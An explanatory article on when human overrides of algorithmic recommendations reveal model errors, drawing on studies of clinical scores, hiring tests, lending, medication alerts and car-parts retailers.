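# When human overrides of AI recommendations reveal errors in the model

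## What an override is and how a recommendation can be wrong

Hospitals, banks, courts, shops and welfare agencies use statistical models to advise the people who decide individual cases. A model turns recorded facts about a case into a score or a proposed action. When the person deciding the case overrides the model, either the decision or the recommendation is usually wrong, and it can be hard to find out which. Researchers in medicine, economics and computer science study overrides to learn whether organisations should allow them and whether they can reveal faults in the models.

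Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with bleeding in the stomach or bowel, and the doctor must either admit her or send her home to have tests later. Many doctors consult the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine items, including blood pressure, pulse, fainting and liver disease, into a total from 0 to 23. Guidelines treat patients who score 0 or 1 as safe to send home. This patient scores 1, but when the doctor asks, she says she takes blood thinners. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, so the doctor admits her. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine et al., 2023) points out that the score has no entry for blood thinners, and her medical record may not list them either.

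A recommendation is the action or score that a model proposes for a case, which a person may accept or reject. Here, the model recommended sending the patient home. The practitioner is the person who sees the recommendation and makes the decision, in this example the doctor. An override is a person's final decision that departs from the recommendation, such as the doctor's decision to admit the patient. Private information is facts about a case that are available to the practitioner but not to the model, such as what the patient told the doctor about her medicines.

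The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the problem its best-known form in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He imagined a formula that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a certain evening. If the professor has just broken his leg, no sensible person would stay with the formula. This case is easy because the injury is certain, almost settles the outcome, and is too rare for anyone to have included it in the formula. Blood thinners are a harder case because they raise the risk of a severe bleed without making one certain. The doctor has to judge how far to depart from the score, and may go too far.

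### Override precision and error capture

A recommendation is either right or wrong, and the practitioner either accepts or overrides it, which gives four possible outcomes. In an invented example, an AI makes 100 recommendations, each a choice between two actions. 20 are wrong, meaning the other action would have turned out better, and the practitioner overrides 15.

| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
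|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Recommendation wrong | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Override precision is the share of overrides in which the recommendation was wrong, here 9 of 15, or 60%. Error capture is the share of the model's wrong recommendations that the practitioner overrode, here 9 of 20, or 45%. One can rise while the other falls. A practitioner who overrides only when certain may reach a high precision but miss most errors. Overriding every recommendation would capture all the errors, but precision would fall to 20%.

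If *e* is the model's error rate, *o* the override rate, *p* override precision and *c* error capture, then *p* × *o* = *c* × *e*, because both sides equal the proportion of cases in the table where the practitioner overrode a wrong recommendation. Overriding a wrong recommendation adds one correct decision and overriding a right one removes one, so overrides change the share of correct decisions by *o* × (2*p* − 1). In the example, this is 0.15 × 0.2, or 3 percentage points, which raises accuracy from 80% to 83%. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, overrides improve decisions only when precision is above one half.

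Overrides need much less precision to be evidence about the model than to improve decisions. A practitioner who picked cases to override at random would be right as often as the model is wrong, which is 20% of the time in the example. Overrides with a precision between 20% and 50% would make decisions worse but would still fall on the model's errors more often than chance.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment whose results fall in this range. In it, 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from a language model. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was wrong in 25% of them. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%. They decided correctly in about 64% of trials, when accepting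 all the advice would have given them 75%. Even so, the advice was wrong more often in the cases they overrode (32%, the override precision) than in those they accepted (22%). They overrode 39% of the wrong advice, which is the error capture. The participants were not professional dealers, and the standard of truth was the opinion of three automotive experts, so the results are weak evidence of how doctors or judges would do.

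The "accepted" column can include different kinds of acceptance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of how people use AI advice, gives the usual definitions of over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). Over-acceptance, also called automation bias, is the narrower error of following a recommendation that one's own information should have led one to reject. The practitioner in the table accepted 11 wrong recommendations, but may have had no sign that some of them were wrong. Acceptance also includes cases where someone had already reached the same view and the recommendation had no influence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore takes the user's first decision into account, and counts over-reliance only where someone abandons a correct answer for wrong advice.

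### Why the override rate settles neither question

Organisations can count overrides far more easily than they can check them, so the override rate is often the only figure available. That rate alone doesn't determine either precision or capture. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right two times in three and users who accept two in three of its recommendations. Final accuracy is 100% if the users override only wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if they override only right ones.

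A change in the override rate is also hard to interpret. Some participants in the car experiment saw only the overall advice. Others also saw what the model concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, with an explanation for each. Those who saw more information overrode the advice less often, in 26% of trials against 35%, and made more correct decisions. But their error capture was also lower, at 35% against 44%. Mishra and colleagues conclude that people had simply become more willing to agree, which led to better decisions because the advice was usually right.

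Hospital records show the same gap between how often people override and how often they should. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of the warnings software displays when a doctor prescribes a drug. Average override rates ranged from 46% to 96%, and the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. In one intensive-care study, doctors overrode about 87% of drug-interaction warnings and about 82% of dose warnings. Reviewers judged none of the interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 85% of the dose overrides.

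The share of overrides judged "appropriate" is only a rough estimate of override precision. Reviewers judged an override appropriate if the doctor's reason was consistent with guidelines, and one acceptable reason was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended. A doctor who gives that reason may well agree that the danger is real.

A very high override rate can also be the correct response to a poor system. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, reviewers found only 28 of 382 medication warnings (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed every warning for the drugs in the study would usually have been right. The researchers chose the drugs whose warnings doctors overrode most, so the figure does not describe the whole system.

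### How a recommendation can be wrong

Alur and colleagues write the outcome of a case as *Y* = *f*(*X*, *U*) + *ε*, where *X* is the facts the model receives, *U* is private information, and *ε* is noise that nobody can foresee. *U* and *ε* correspond to two different kinds of error.

Chance error comes from *ε*. In their data on 3,617 patients with bleeding, roughly 4 in 100 of those who scored 0 or 1 later needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days, or returned to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. These outcomes do not make a model faulty if it put the risk at 4%.

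A missing input comes from *U*. If blood thinners raise the risk and the score omits them, it will tend to underestimate the risk for patients who take them. More records of the same nine items will not correct this error.

A model may also have the wrong target. Courts care whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data record arrests, and police make more arrests where they patrol more. A model that predicts arrests accurately can therefore overstate the danger from people in heavily policed districts, and no test of its accuracy against arrest data will show the problem. Child protection has a similar problem. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which is used in Pennsylvania to score calls about possible child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The tool predicts whether the authorities will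 later remove the child from home and whether someone will call about the child again. Neither event is the same as harm to the child.

Weighing errors wrongly is a separate fault, because a model can predict the right thing well and still have its cutoff in the wrong place. For the bleeding patients, admitting only those who scored above 7 gave the most correct decisions overall. That rule was right for 79% of patients, against 60% for the guideline's rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1. But choosing a cutoff by overall accuracy treats a needless night in hospital and a missed haemorrhage as equally bad. The more accurate rule caught only 73% of the patients who had a bad outcome, while the guideline's rule caught 98%. About 42% of all the patients had such an outcome, so the more accurate rule would have sent home around 400 patients with bad outcomes, instead of around 30.

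A recommendation can also be wrong because of broken code or data. After Allegheny County introduced its tool, staff discovered that live database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some inputs, which could leave part of a family's history out of the calculation. Most scores were the same or nearly so, but some were more than 12 points too low. In other cases, the code runs as written but the rule is badly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a suicide-risk warning at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. A diagnosis such as depression on the patient's general problem list could trigger the warning, whatever the reason for the admission. Staff overrode it 98% of the time.

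Finally, conditions can change while the model stays the same. Another Mayo warning alerts staff when a patient is not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no logical error and no change to the warning, but the hospital had ended universal masking at about that time, which Al Wahsh and colleagues count as one of several causes.

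Five of these six kinds of error are misspecification, a fault in how the model was set up (missing inputs, wrong target, wrong costs, broken code or outdated data). Misspecification produces repeated errors of the same kind, whereas chance error does not repeat in a recognisable form. A single case rarely shows which kind of error has occurred. If a patient with a score of 1 goes home and bleeds, the cause may be bad luck or the blood thinners, and only a run of similar patients can show which. The classification can also change over time, because variation that looks random now may later be explained by an input that has started to be recorded.

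### Why people override

Practitioners would most like to attribute their overrides to private information, and the records contain many examples. In the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, one of the most common reasons doctors gave was that the patient had already taken the drug without trouble.

A practitioner may instead be pursuing a different goal from the model's. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) points out that a recommender serving two people who want different things must be misaligned with at least one of them. In Allegheny County, hotline staff also had to consider resources and recent investigations, so a worker could trust the score and still decline to follow it. If the organisation shares the worker's goal, such an override shows that the model has the wrong target or gives the wrong weight to different errors, but if the goal is the worker's alone,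 the override reveals nothing about the model.

Self-interest is another of these private goals. A doctor may admit a patient because they fear a lawsuit, and a driver may ignore directions that help the company more than the driver.

People often mistrust a tool after seeing it make a mistake. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for the tendency to then disregard the tool, even when it remains the better predictor. Habit is harder to identify. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, describes a field study in which ride-hailing drivers were less likely to follow a suggested location if it contradicted their own past experience. The drivers could have been stubborn, or they could have had information the software lacked. Prejudice can also lead people to override recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), on algorithms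 in the courts, reports evidence that some departures from recommended sentences may stem from bias against black defendants.

A fatigued clinician may override a warning without forming any view of the case. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two Saudi hospitals where the software produced 323 warnings for every 100 drugs that doctors ordered for inpatients. Staff overrode 95% of all warnings, and for 37.7% nobody recorded a reason. An override made out of fatigue is poor evidence that the particular warning was wrong, but many such overrides suggest that the system warns too often.

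In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang ask whether overrides add valuable private information or reintroduce human biases and mistakes. This is hard to determine, partly because many outcomes can be observed only after one of the two possible decisions. There are three positions on how to treat overrides. The first is that they are mostly mistakes and organisations should make them rare. The second, which De-Arteaga and colleagues defend, is that the practitioner should have the final say, because any model will sometimes fail and someone must be free to contradict it. The third, close to what the Mayo team did with its most-ignored warnings, is that organisations should log overrides and study them as fault reports, whether or not they let the override stand.

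## The case that overrides are mostly mistakes

People who want organisations to make overrides rare usually start with studies that compare experts with formulas. Researchers give both the same facts about the same cases and count which predicts correctly more often. About 20 such comparisons existed when Meehl published his book in 1954, and the formula matched or beat the expert in every one. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl cites a later review of 136 studies from many fields, no more than 5% of which favoured the clinician.

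### Why people see too many broken legs

In 1989 Meehl and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, set out the argument in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, published in *Science*, beginning with why formulas predict better than clinicians. A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a clinician's answer can shift with tiredness or the memory of a recent patient. A formula's weights also come from recorded outcomes. Clinicians learn theirs from experience, which teaches them little if they never hear what happened to most of the people they judged.

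Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians usually failed to beat the formula even when they had extra information, such as an interview with the patient. This finding addresses the objection that comparing the two on the same facts is unfair because it prevents clinicians from using private information, which is the main reason to allow overrides.

Researchers in this tradition accept that "broken legs" occur, meaning cases where a person knows a decisive fact that the model lacks, but they argue that people see many more of them than there are. Dawes, Faust and Meehl described a study in which clinicians used intelligence tests to diagnose progressive brain dysfunction. A statistical rule classified 83% of patients correctly, while experienced clinicians working without it classified 58% correctly. When experienced clinicians could see the rule's answer and override it, they got 75%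 right. The rule helped them, but they would have done better by always following it.

Even careful practitioners can make mostly mistaken overrides when real exceptions are rare. In an invented example, a rule is right in 98 of 100 cases, and the other two are real broken legs. A practitioner recognises both, but also mistakes 5 of the 98 ordinary cases for exceptions. The false alarm rate is only about 5%, yet just 2 of the 7 overrides are correct, a precision of 29%, and accuracy falls from 98% to 95%. The rarer real exceptions are, the lower the false alarm rate must be for overrides to improve accuracy.

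The argument also assumes that practitioners can't reliably tell a real exception from an imagined one when they decide. If they could, it would be enough to tell them to override only when they are sure. Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted that clinicians who overrode more sparingly might beat the formula, but said that nobody had tested this properly. The older comparisons of experts with formulas don't help much, because in most of them the expert never saw the formula's answer and so had nothing to override.

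### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied managers who saw a recommendation before deciding. Their data cover 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry, exam marking or call-centre work. All 15 bought an online test from one company. Applicants answered questions about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour at work, and an algorithm rated them green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (lowest). About 48% were rated green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to use the ratings but let them hire whom they preferred.

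Half of the workers who had left these jobs did so within 99 days, although the firms had paid for training that often took several weeks. Hoffman and colleagues therefore judged a hire mainly by how long the person stayed. Among workers who had already left, those rated green had stayed 122 days on average, those rated yellow 110 and those rated red 92.

The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare workers hired with and without it, after adjusting for differences between sites and for general trends. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), a summary of the study's first version, reports that testing increased job tenure by about 15%. The 2017 revision puts the increase at just over 25%, or about 14% when counting only workers who had already left. All three figures support the premise that the test contained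 useful information.

#### Counting exceptions

The study counts an exception when a manager hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one goes unhired. Simple counts would mislead, because some managers have more opportunities than others. A manager whose applicants are all green cannot make an exception at all. Hoffman and colleagues therefore divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible in that pool of applicants, given how many people the manager hired:

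exception rate = [*Y*<sub>hired</sub> × *G*<sub>unhired</sub> + *R*<sub>hired</sub> × (*G*<sub>unhired</sub> + *Y*<sub>unhired</sub>)] ÷ maximum possible

Suppose 10 green, 5 yellow and 5 red applicants apply for four posts, and the manager hires two greens, one yellow and one red. The yellow hire passes over 8 greens, and the red hire passes over 8 greens and 4 yellows, which makes 20 exceptions. Hiring four reds would have made 60, the maximum, so the exception rate is one third. The average exception rate across nearly 3,700 real applicant pools was 22%.

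A high rate could mean that a manager knows a lot about the applicants or that the manager is biased. To separate the two, Hoffman and colleagues modelled the manager's satisfaction with a hire as

*U* = (1 − *k*)*a* + *kb*

where *a* is the worker's value to the firm, *b* is anything else that appeals to the manager, and *k*, between 0 and 1, is the weight the manager gives to *b*. The manager does not see *a* directly but gets an imperfect impression of it from interviews and CVs. *b* may be a shared hobby, or a trait that the manager wrongly takes for a sign of talent, so *k* covers honest mistakes as well as favouritism. Better impressions and a higher *k* both lead to more exceptions, but they have opposite effects on the quality of hires. If managers made exceptions only because they knew more, those who made the most exceptions would hire the best workers.

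The data showed the reverse. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation (roughly 10 percentage points) above average, the people they hired stayed about 6% less time. A firm staffed by managers who rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep its workers about 15% longer than one staffed by managers who often did (the 90th percentile). This 15% is separate from the 15% gain from testing. The test lengthened tenure by about 26% at sites with an average exception rate, but by only about 10% at sites one standard deviation higher.

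#### Were the pools the same?

Because this was not an experiment, managers who made many exceptions may have faced weaker applicants or worse local conditions. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same site and adjusted for the number of applicants, the share hired, the shares of greens and yellows, and local unemployment. They also averaged each manager's rate over all of that manager's pools, typically about 18, so that one unusually poor set of greens would matter less. With these adjustments, the link between exceptions and shorter tenure shrank only slightly.

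The data record hires but not job offers, which is a more awkward gap. If every green applicant turns down an offer and the manager then hires a yellow applicant, the records show an exception that the manager never chose to make. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely, and the result held. These pools accounted for 84% of hires.

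Hoffman and colleagues also looked at cases in which a manager hired a yellow or red applicant over someone with a better rating, who then started at the firm in a later month. Greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. The evidence is much firmer against hiring reds over better-rated applicants than against hiring yellows over greens. The comparison leaves out applicants the firm never hired, and people still willing to take the job months later may be those with the fewest alternatives, who would stay longer anyway. As a partial check, the researchers found that a delay before starting was not related to worker quality.

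#### Is tenure the right measure?

Managers may value something other than tenure. A manager might knowingly hire someone who will leave early but work faster in the meantime. In that case, the exceptions would look like mistakes only because the researchers had measured the wrong thing.

Hoffman and colleagues tested this with data on output per hour, such as calls handled or exams marked, for about 62,000 workers at six of the firms. If managers were trading tenure for speed, those who made more exceptions should have hired faster workers. A manager one standard deviation above average in exceptions hired workers who completed 0.11 fewer units an hour, against an average of 8.4. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a very small gain in speed. This answers the objection about speed, but the workers could still differ in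 how careful they were or how much they helped colleagues, although helpfulness matters less in jobs that people do alone.

Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could limit discretion, especially for managers who make many exceptions. Alternatively, firms could keep discretion and give managers more feedback or link their pay to the results of their hiring. They also warn that limits could demoralise managers and would be bad for any who have valuable information. The managers in the study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their mistakes. A manager's impressions may be more useful in skilled work, or where the manager later sees how each hire turns out.

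The findings concern managers' averages and do not identify which exceptions were mistakes.

### Loans decided by machine

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending that compared an algorithm with human underwriters, the staff who decide whether to lend and on what terms. Randomisation kept differences between applicants from skewing the comparison. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates than the underwriters' loans.

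Human underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters fell behind on riskier and more complex loans, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly steady. This counts against a common defence of discretion, that software can handle routine cases but difficult ones need an experienced person. Jansen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to people's limited capacity to analyse complex problems and partly to conflicts between an underwriter's interests and the lender's. The gap was wider around underwriting thresholds where such conflicts were more likely.

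The experiment compares a machine process with a human one and does not measure overrides. It supports the premise that formulas beat judgment on average when real money is at stake. But an underwriter who makes worse decisions than the algorithm on most loans might still recognise a few that the algorithm gets badly wrong, and the difference in average profit cannot show whether this happens.

### Doctors who depart from guidelines

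Findings from low-skilled hiring and car loans may not seem to apply to medicine, where doctors train for years and see their patients in person. In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022) studied doctors treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Untreated patients have roughly a 5% risk of stroke each year. Blood thinners reduce that risk by about two thirds but more than double the risk of major bleeding, so doctors must decide which patients should take them.

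A score called CHADS2 helps with this choice. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke. American guidelines from 2006 recommended blood thinners for patients who scored 2 or more, and allowed aspirin alone for those who scored 0 or 1.

Doctors can override the score only if they know about it, so Abaluck and colleagues searched the clinical notes of nearly 5,800 doctors in the US veterans' health service and counted each doctor as aware of the score from their first note that mentioned it. Before then, doctors prescribed blood thinners to about half their patients, with little regard to the score. Afterwards, prescriptions fell by about 5 percentage points for low-scoring patients and rose by about 2 points for high-scoring ones. Even then, doctors departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

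#### Estimating what the departures cost

To judge these decisions, Abaluck and colleagues used machine learning on data from eight randomised trials to estimate how the benefit of treatment varied with patients' characteristics, including some that CHADS2 omits. They checked the method by predicting each trial's results from the others. They then applied the estimates to about 113,000 veterans and simulated what would have happened under different rules.

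Treating every patient would have prevented 409 strokes per 10,000 patients in a year and caused 187 major bleeds. The doctors treated 49.8% of patients and prevented 49.4% of those strokes, about as many as choosing patients at random would have prevented. The table applies each policy to the same number of prescriptions.

| Who receives blood thinners | Share of preventable strokes prevented | Strokes prevented per 10,000 patients |
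|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 49.4% | about 202 |
| Patients with the highest CHADS2 scores | 56.3% | about 230 |
| Patients with the largest estimated benefit | 60.3% | about 247 |

Strict use of CHADS2 would prevent 14% more strokes than the doctors did, and the best rule would prevent 22% more. Making every doctor aware of the score, while leaving them free to depart from it, would increase strokes prevented per bleed by only about 1%. People who want doctors to have less discretion care most about this contrast, because hospitals that publish a good rule and leave its use to doctors would get very little of the available benefit.

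#### Could the doctors have known more?

One weakness of the simulation is how it treats the risk of bleeding. Doctors often cite this risk when they are reluctant to prescribe blood thinners, especially to frail patients. Abaluck and colleagues found no reliable differences between patients in how much the drugs raised the risk, so they assumed the same increase for everyone. A doctor who correctly withheld the drug from a patient likely to bleed would therefore get no credit for it.

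They tested this explanation by adding records of falls, previous bleeding, liver disease, alcohol abuse and other signs of frailty, which explained very little about who received treatment. In another simulation, they moved prescriptions only between patients with a similar predicted risk of death, and the best rule still prevented 19% more strokes. They also cite a survey in which doctors' estimates of the rate of brain haemorrhage from warfarin, the main blood thinner, were more than ten times too high. An error that large would lead doctors to depart from the guideline often, believing they were being prudent.

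Abaluck and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that doctors had private information about things the trials never measured. If they did, their real decisions were better than the simulation suggests. The comparison with random choice shows that doctors made little use of the measured facts that predict benefit, but the evidence about their use of unmeasured facts is indirect.

#### What doctors do for their own families

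*A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) makes it harder to blame departures from guidelines on ignorance. The study used Swedish records to measure how often patients' treatment followed 63 guidelines on prescription drugs. It compared patients who were doctors, or had one as a partner, parent or child, with other patients of similar age, income and education. If people departed from guidelines because they did not know or understand them, medical families should have followed them more closely, but they did not.

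Doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines 50.6% of the time, compared with 54.4% for other patients. For doctors alone, the gap was more than twice as large, at 8.4 percentage points. Medical families were less likely to follow both guidelines that advised taking a drug and guidelines that advised avoiding one, so they were not simply readier to take medicines.

These patients had good reason to care about the result, and a doctor treating a relative has no obvious motive to put someone else's interests first. That makes carelessness and self-protection less likely explanations. The two remaining explanations, that medical families know when a guideline does not suit them and that training makes people overconfident, are hard to tell apart.

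The results for pregnant women give some support to the first explanation, since one would expect informed patients to depart more often from weaker advice. The gap was 2.3 percentage points where the guideline's warning against a drug was weaker and 1.2 points where it was stronger. For the other guidelines that Finkelstein and colleagues could grade, however, the gap was nearly the same whether the evidence was strong or weak.

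The gap was largest for antibiotic guidelines, at 5.2 points. These guidelines favour drugs that act on fewer kinds of bacteria, partly to protect the public from resistance, even when a broader drug might suit the individual patient. A family that ignores this advice may have a different goal, in which case the departure reveals no error in the guideline.

Finkelstein and colleagues did not measure whether the departures improved anyone's health, and they say it is unclear what the results imply patients should do. Their records also reflect both the doctor's and the patient's choices, because a patient can decline to collect a prescribed drug. The study therefore does not overturn the finding on strokes. It does show that departures from guidelines persist among people with medical knowledge and a personal stake, so more training is unlikely to eliminate them.

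### What harm on average leaves open

If managers' exceptions shorten tenure and doctors' departures from recommendations lead to more strokes, an organisation has good reason to accept fewer overrides. The overrides can still contain information, though. In the hiring model, the worker's value to the firm still influences the manager's choice as long as *k* is below 1 and the manager's impressions are not pure noise. The yellow applicants a manager hires will then tend to be better than the yellows the manager rejects, even if they are worse than the greens passed over.

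Suppose greens would stay 120 days on average and yellows 90, but the yellows a manager picks stay 105. Each exception loses the firm an average of 15 days compared with hiring a green. The manager has still beaten a random choice among the yellows by 15 days, and so must have noticed something the test did not capture. Hoffman and colleagues compared exceptions with the greens passed over, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to allow exceptions. Finding out whether exceptions contain information would require comparing them with the rejected yellows, but most of those never start work and so have no tenure to measure.

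The seven overrides in the 100-case example also made decisions worse overall, but both of the rule's errors were among the overridden cases.

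## The case for leaving the final say with the practitioner

Managers and doctors whose overrides do harm on average may still have information the model lacks. Nobody can list in advance every fact that will matter, so some of what patients, customers and suppliers tell practitioners will never reach a model. An organisation that forbids overrides loses this information. It also prevents anyone from acting when the model's data feed breaks, as it did in Allegheny County.

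In its strongest form, the position does not require practitioners to be right most of the time. The rule that override precision must exceed one half assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally serious. Let *G* be the benefit of overriding a wrong recommendation, *L* the harm of overriding a right one, and *p* override precision. Overrides then do more good than harm when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

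Suppose catching a severe bleed does nine times as much good as a needless admission does harm. Doctors who admit patients despite a low Glasgow-Blatchford score then do more good than harm if more than 10% of those patients needed to stay. About 4% of low-scoring patients had a bad outcome, so a doctor who admitted them at random would do more harm than good. A doctor who asked about blood thinners would only need the answers to help identify a group whose risk was above 10%.

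How often practitioners meet such a threshold depends on what they know and how well they use it. Most of the evidence comes from retailers, forecasters and lenders, because they can measure the results in sales, errors and unpaid bills.

### Buyers who refused to drop products

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, studied an American retailer of replacement car parts. Its buyers choose what the stores stock, which is difficult because a car has about 30,000 parts and most fit no other model. Stores turn over their stock only about once a year. A customer with a broken car will not wait for a back order, so a store without the part usually loses the sale.

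The company built a tool that flagged weak products for removal, to free shelf space. It forecast demand for each item in each store using data including local car registrations, the weather and the product's sales history. Buyers vetoed more than half of the removals. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the retailer wanted to know whether buyers vetoed removals out of pride or because they knew something. For 12 months it honoured the vetoes in some stores and ignored them in others, with the researchers assigning stores at random. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

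Stores that honoured the vetoes were 5.77% less profitable than stores that followed the tool. But for growth-stage products, those new to the market, the vetoes raised profit by more than 23%. The overall figure was negative because the vast majority of car parts are mature or in decline.

A new part has little or no sales history, so the tool had almost no data to use. Buyers could ask the manufacturers. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts from a dealership, which orders them from the manufacturer, so the manufacturer sees which parts are selling before independent shops do. Buyers and suppliers told the researchers that they discussed such things all the time. These interviews establish that buyers had a source of private information, but not how much of the 23% came from it.

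Letting buyers veto any recommendation cost this retailer money, but banning vetoes altogether would have given up the gain on new parts. The retailer could have done better than either by allowing vetoes only on new parts.

### Merchants who corrected the forecast

Five years later, a second experiment at a car-parts chain was more favorable to the staff's judgment. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes merchants who could change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock levels. Profit was 4.92% higher than when the algorithm used its own forecast unchanged.

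The experiment covered 17,476 products, 96 suppliers and 24 merchants. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in a web appendix, set out when a person's changes make forecasts more accurate. Let *ε* be the error in the model's forecast (the forecast minus true demand) and *η* the merchant's change to it. The new error is *ε* + *η*, and its variance is

var(*ε* + *η*) = var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*)

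Every round of changes adds its own variance, var(*η*). The covariance, cov(*ε*, *η*), is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Their changes reduce the total variance only if this covariance is below −½ var(*η*). A merchant can therefore have useful information, move forecasts in the right direction, and still make them worse by moving them too far.

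In the experiment, var(*η*) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the variance of the error fell by 1,768. Dividing 2,065 by 2,361 gives 0.87, which means that when merchants moved a forecast by 100 units, it had needed to move about 87 units in that direction on average. The break-even figure is 50, just as override precision must exceed one half.

Merchants changed the average forecast very little. Someone who knows only that a model's forecasts are usually too high can correct them by lowering every one, but that would also lower the average. These merchants must have known which products had inaccurate forecasts, either from private information or from making better use of the available data than the model did.

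Their success varied by product. The table gives the average squared forecast error, scaled by the number of stores, so lower figures are better.

| Products | Model's forecast alone | After merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Growth stage | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| High margin | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low margin | 2.18 | 2.69 |

Among established products, merchants improved the forecasts for high-margin items and probably worsened them for low-margin ones, though the estimate for low-margin items is too imprecise to rule out no effect. As a result, average accuracy hardly changed, but profit still rose on the high-margin items, where a stocking error costs more.

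The 20% of products with the highest margins accounted for 97% of the total gain in profit. Between the 10th and 40th percentiles of margin, the merchants' changes slightly reduced profit. Kesavan and colleagues calculate that the total gain would have been about 7% larger if merchants had changed forecasts only in the three deciles where their changes helped most. The merchants changed forecasts almost as often for established low-margin products (79%) as for established high-margin ones (82%), although their changes to the high-margin forecasts were larger.

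### Why one experiment found a loss and the other a gain

The mix of old and new products does not seem to explain the difference between the two experiments' results. Buyers in the first experiment did well only with new products, but growth-stage products made up just 3% of the second, where merchants also raised profit on established products with high margins.

A more promising explanation is what each company asked its staff to do. Suppose a part is worth stocking only if a store will sell at least five a year. The algorithm predicts two and recommends removing the part, but a buyer has heard something that makes three more likely. If the buyer can only accept or veto the removal, they may veto it because of the good news, and the store keeps a part that loses money. If the buyer can change the forecast to three, the algorithm weighs the new forecast against the cost of stock and still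 removes the part.

Laboratory evidence supports this division of work. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a method by Flicker (2025) that takes managers' forecasts, corrects them for bias and calculates an order from them. Across eight experiments, these orders did better than both the managers' own orders and purely algorithmic ones.

The direction of the correction may also have mattered. A buyer who vetoes a removal is in effect claiming that the tool's forecast is too low, and vetoes could correct only that error, while merchants in the second experiment could move a forecast up or down. Neither experiment compared vetoes with forecast changes directly, and the algorithms and periods differed, so both explanations remain conjectures. But company forecasting records suggest that people are worse at raising forecasts than at lowering them.

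### Adjusted forecasts in company planning

Many companies use software to forecast demand, then have planners review and adjust the forecasts. In 2009 Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and co-authors examined such forecasts at four supply-chain companies. According to *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the results, small adjustments tended to reduce accuracy and larger ones to improve it. A planner who knows about a promotion or a lost customer has reason to make a large change, whereas many small changes may be little more than tinkering.

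Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies in *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025). Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially when large. Optimism or pressure to meet sales targets could produce this pattern.

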